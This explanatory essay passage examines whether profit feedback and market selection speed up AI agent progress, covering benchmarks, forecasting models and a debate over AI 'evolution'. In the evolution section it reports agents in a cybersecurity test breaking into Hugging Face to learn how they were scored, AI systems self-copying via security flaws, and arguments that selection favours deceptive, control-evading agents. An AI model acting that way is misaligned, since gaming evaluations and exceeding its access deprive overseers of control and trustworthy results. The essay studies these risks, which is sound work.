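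A developer who collects data on agents' profits learns from it far faster than bankruptcy eliminates unprofitable agents. If profit feedback speeds up progress, the gains should appear first at companies that see results from many agents, such as AI developers, freelance marketplaces and advertising platforms. An independent agent with its own wallet and clients is in a poor position to learn unless it shares its records with others.

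### Progress from new models

New base models have recently brought larger gains than most profit loops could detect, let alone produce. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

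That is a gain of almost 39 percentage points in 13 months. A freelance agent would need only about 20 jobs with each model to detect a difference this large. Two copies working side by side would finish those jobs in four days. Measuring what a profit loop contributes therefore requires keeping the base model fixed.

Higher scores don't guarantee profits. Qu and colleagues cite the index as evidence that agents can already earn enough on some tasks to cover their costs, but they note that such benchmarks test each task in isolation. When Claude Fable 5.2 had to find its own customers in Andon Labs' test, all five of its businesses lost money.

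### Slow feedback in earlier forecasts

Slow feedback was central to one of the best-known forecasts of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One input was the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience a model needs, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. This is close to a detection time for changes to the model. Other things being equal, a horizon a thousand times longer required a thousand times more computing.

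Cotra considered three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. If each job in the freelance example takes an hour, 1,560 jobs take 65 days of continuous work, which falls in the longest range.

The longest horizons now look less relevant. Developers have trained models mostly on quick feedback, such as the next word of a text or the result of a software test, and the models can now do work that takes a person a day or more. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because training on short tasks now seemed more likely to be enough. Slow feedback from profits doesn't imply slow progress in AI, because abilities learned on quick tasks can carry over to long ones.

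In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that imitating human data cannot take AI far beyond what people already know. They think agents should instead learn from long streams of their own experience. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, and profit is one of many examples they list.

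Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof is good evidence for learning from experience but weak evidence for learning from profit, since the checker was reliable and cost little to run. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that the wait for results in the physical world may naturally slow self-improvement.

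### Profit as funding

Profit can also speed up progress by paying for it, even when it provides almost no information about which agent is better. In the freelance example, the better agent needs about 400 jobs to earn $100. The outcomes of those jobs provide about 13% of the evidence needed to confirm a five-point improvement. The $100 would buy at least 2,500 reliably scored coding attempts at the Huxley-Gödel Machine's cost of under four cents each. Those attempts would provide about 80% of the evidence needed to confirm a five-point improvement in coding, roughly six times the share provided by the job outcomes.

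The same is probably true on a larger scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, and the group's median estimate for current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. If a company spends a constant share of its revenue on computing, its computing budget grows as fast as its revenue. It can then train a better model, which improves every agent that uses it, including agents that have never made a profit.

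Funding still involves selection, because customers and investors give more money to some AI companies than to others. But there are only a few leading companies, and investors often pay for computers years before any profit arrives. Investors decide largely based on what they expect AI to earn, so funding could fall sharply if they lowered their expectations, even if the agents were still improving.

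If profit matters mainly as a signal, agents with good feedback should pull ahead of others that use the same model. If it matters mainly as funding, agents should improve together when a new model comes out, regardless of their own track records. The evidence from language-model agents so far fits the second prediction much better.

### Forecasts that do not need market selection

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts don't seem to depend on market selection. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI.

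Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts METR's central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds progress up by a factor of about

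1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In this loop, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Researchers can judge the results with benchmarks and experiments, and no agent has to earn money or go bankrupt.

The group's earlier model does use revenue, but as a measure of capability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. One of their three methods estimates how much revenue an AI company would have at that point. Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

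In a simplified version of that method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the estimated date is spring 2028.

These models include some delays. In the August version, software improvements take effect only after a new training run, which makes extremely fast progress less likely. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months for the step from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at almost every intellectual task. Lifland expects that modelling data shortages would lengthen the timelines a bit. But the AI Futures Project does not describe any delay while markets discover which agents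 are good, so evidence that markets do this slowly doesn't count against its forecasts.

Slow feedback could still matter if research comes to depend on outcomes that are hard to check. According to 凤凰网, METR's figure comes from a combined score, and most of the tests in it have clear goals and verifiable results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on changes in people and organisations.

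Profit is one of the few ways to score open-ended work such as running a company, so it would be most useful where better tests are missing. However, it also tends to be slow and noisy in those cases. The gains on the Remote Labor Index show that progress on varied projects can be fast without profit feedback.

### The dispute over evolution in the wild

Some researchers expect selection to shape AI whether or not anyone plans it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies will copy and adapt successful systems, which meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Selection would then favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will often outcompete the law-abiding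 agent.

Hendrycks adds that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and that an AI generation could last minutes. But when results depend mostly on luck, making generations a hundred times shorter makes each round of selection about ten times weaker. Agents then improve only about ten times faster, and only if rewriting keeps supplying variety without doing harm on average. If rewriting usually does slight harm, the harm accumulates a hundred times as fast. An agent that runs for only a few minutes may also not finish a job.

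Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but reject the conclusion that this will make AI systems selfish. Dogs evolved under selection too, and breeders made many of them gentle and obedient. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. AI systems are domesticated while people decide which ones to copy, and they "go feral" if they copy themselves without supervision. Market competition doesn't have to favour dangerous products either. Airlines became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it.

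The comparison with airlines is limited because passengers hear about crashes, but clients may never notice an agent's hidden faults. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft and has many more uses.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, but they worry much more that the first could become the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeding has made farm animals easier to control, whereas breeding AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping. Imperfect controls would make this worse by favouring AI that evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

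In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. He also points out that people chose the benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had presented as a step towards an ecosystem.

Chess is a weak analogy for agents with access to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to METR's August investigation, they seemed to do this mainly to find out how the evaluators scored the test. No market had selected these agents for escaping, so the incident doesn't support an evolutionary explanation, but it does show that capable systems can get past controls without such selection.

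*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that animal breeders also relied on outward traits for thousands of years. Boudry still supports the three researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators first need a measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls.

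An automaton that decides to fund a child agent is feral by Boudry and Friederich's test, even if all its customers are human. Low earnings currently limit such agents, because a lineage that earns 2% of its costs will die out without subsidies. That limit would not stop agents that steal computing power.

The dispute is mostly about which traits selection would favour, and less about how fast agents would become more capable. Both sides describe faster ways to improve than waiting for unprofitable agents to go bankrupt. Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to pass on what they have learned and to improve by design. Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow innovations from one another, which weakens natural selection by mixing lineages. That borrowing also spreads good ideas sooner. Even fast selection doesn't guarantee better agents, as Pilgrim and colleagues found when their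 market charged for words.

### What would make selection fast

Three developments could make profit loops much faster. The first is agents that can diagnose their own losses. Suppose clients reject 50% of a freelance agent's jobs, 10% for lateness and 40% for other reasons. If a change halves the number of late jobs, acceptance rises from 50% to 55%, which takes 1,560 jobs per version to confirm. An agent that tracks late jobs separately only has to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, which takes about 430 jobs per version. If it can tell from its logs why a job was late, it may be able to fix the problem after a single late job.

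But the diagnosis has to be right. The DXAP trading agents often wrote notes that preserved their mistakes, and Qu and colleagues warn that agents that revise their own strategies may overfit to short-term results. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. Better diagnosis is the development most likely to follow from general AI progress, because stronger models should be better at identifying problems and their causes.

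Good simulators would also help. If a simulated job cost four cents, a developer could run all 3,120 jobs in the comparison for about $125. But if the simulated clients overrated the new version by five points, extra runs would only make the developer more confident in an improvement that doesn't exist. The developer would have to keep checking the simulator against real clients, which would again be slow.

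Shared memory would give independent agents some of the advantages of a large developer. If a thousand agents shared records of their jobs in a common format, each could learn from 5,000 outcomes a day instead of five. They would need a reason to share, since a useful lesson also helps their competitors, and some way to detect false records. They would also become more alike, so one wrong lesson could spread to all of them overnight, leaving no agents working the old way whose results could reveal the mistake.
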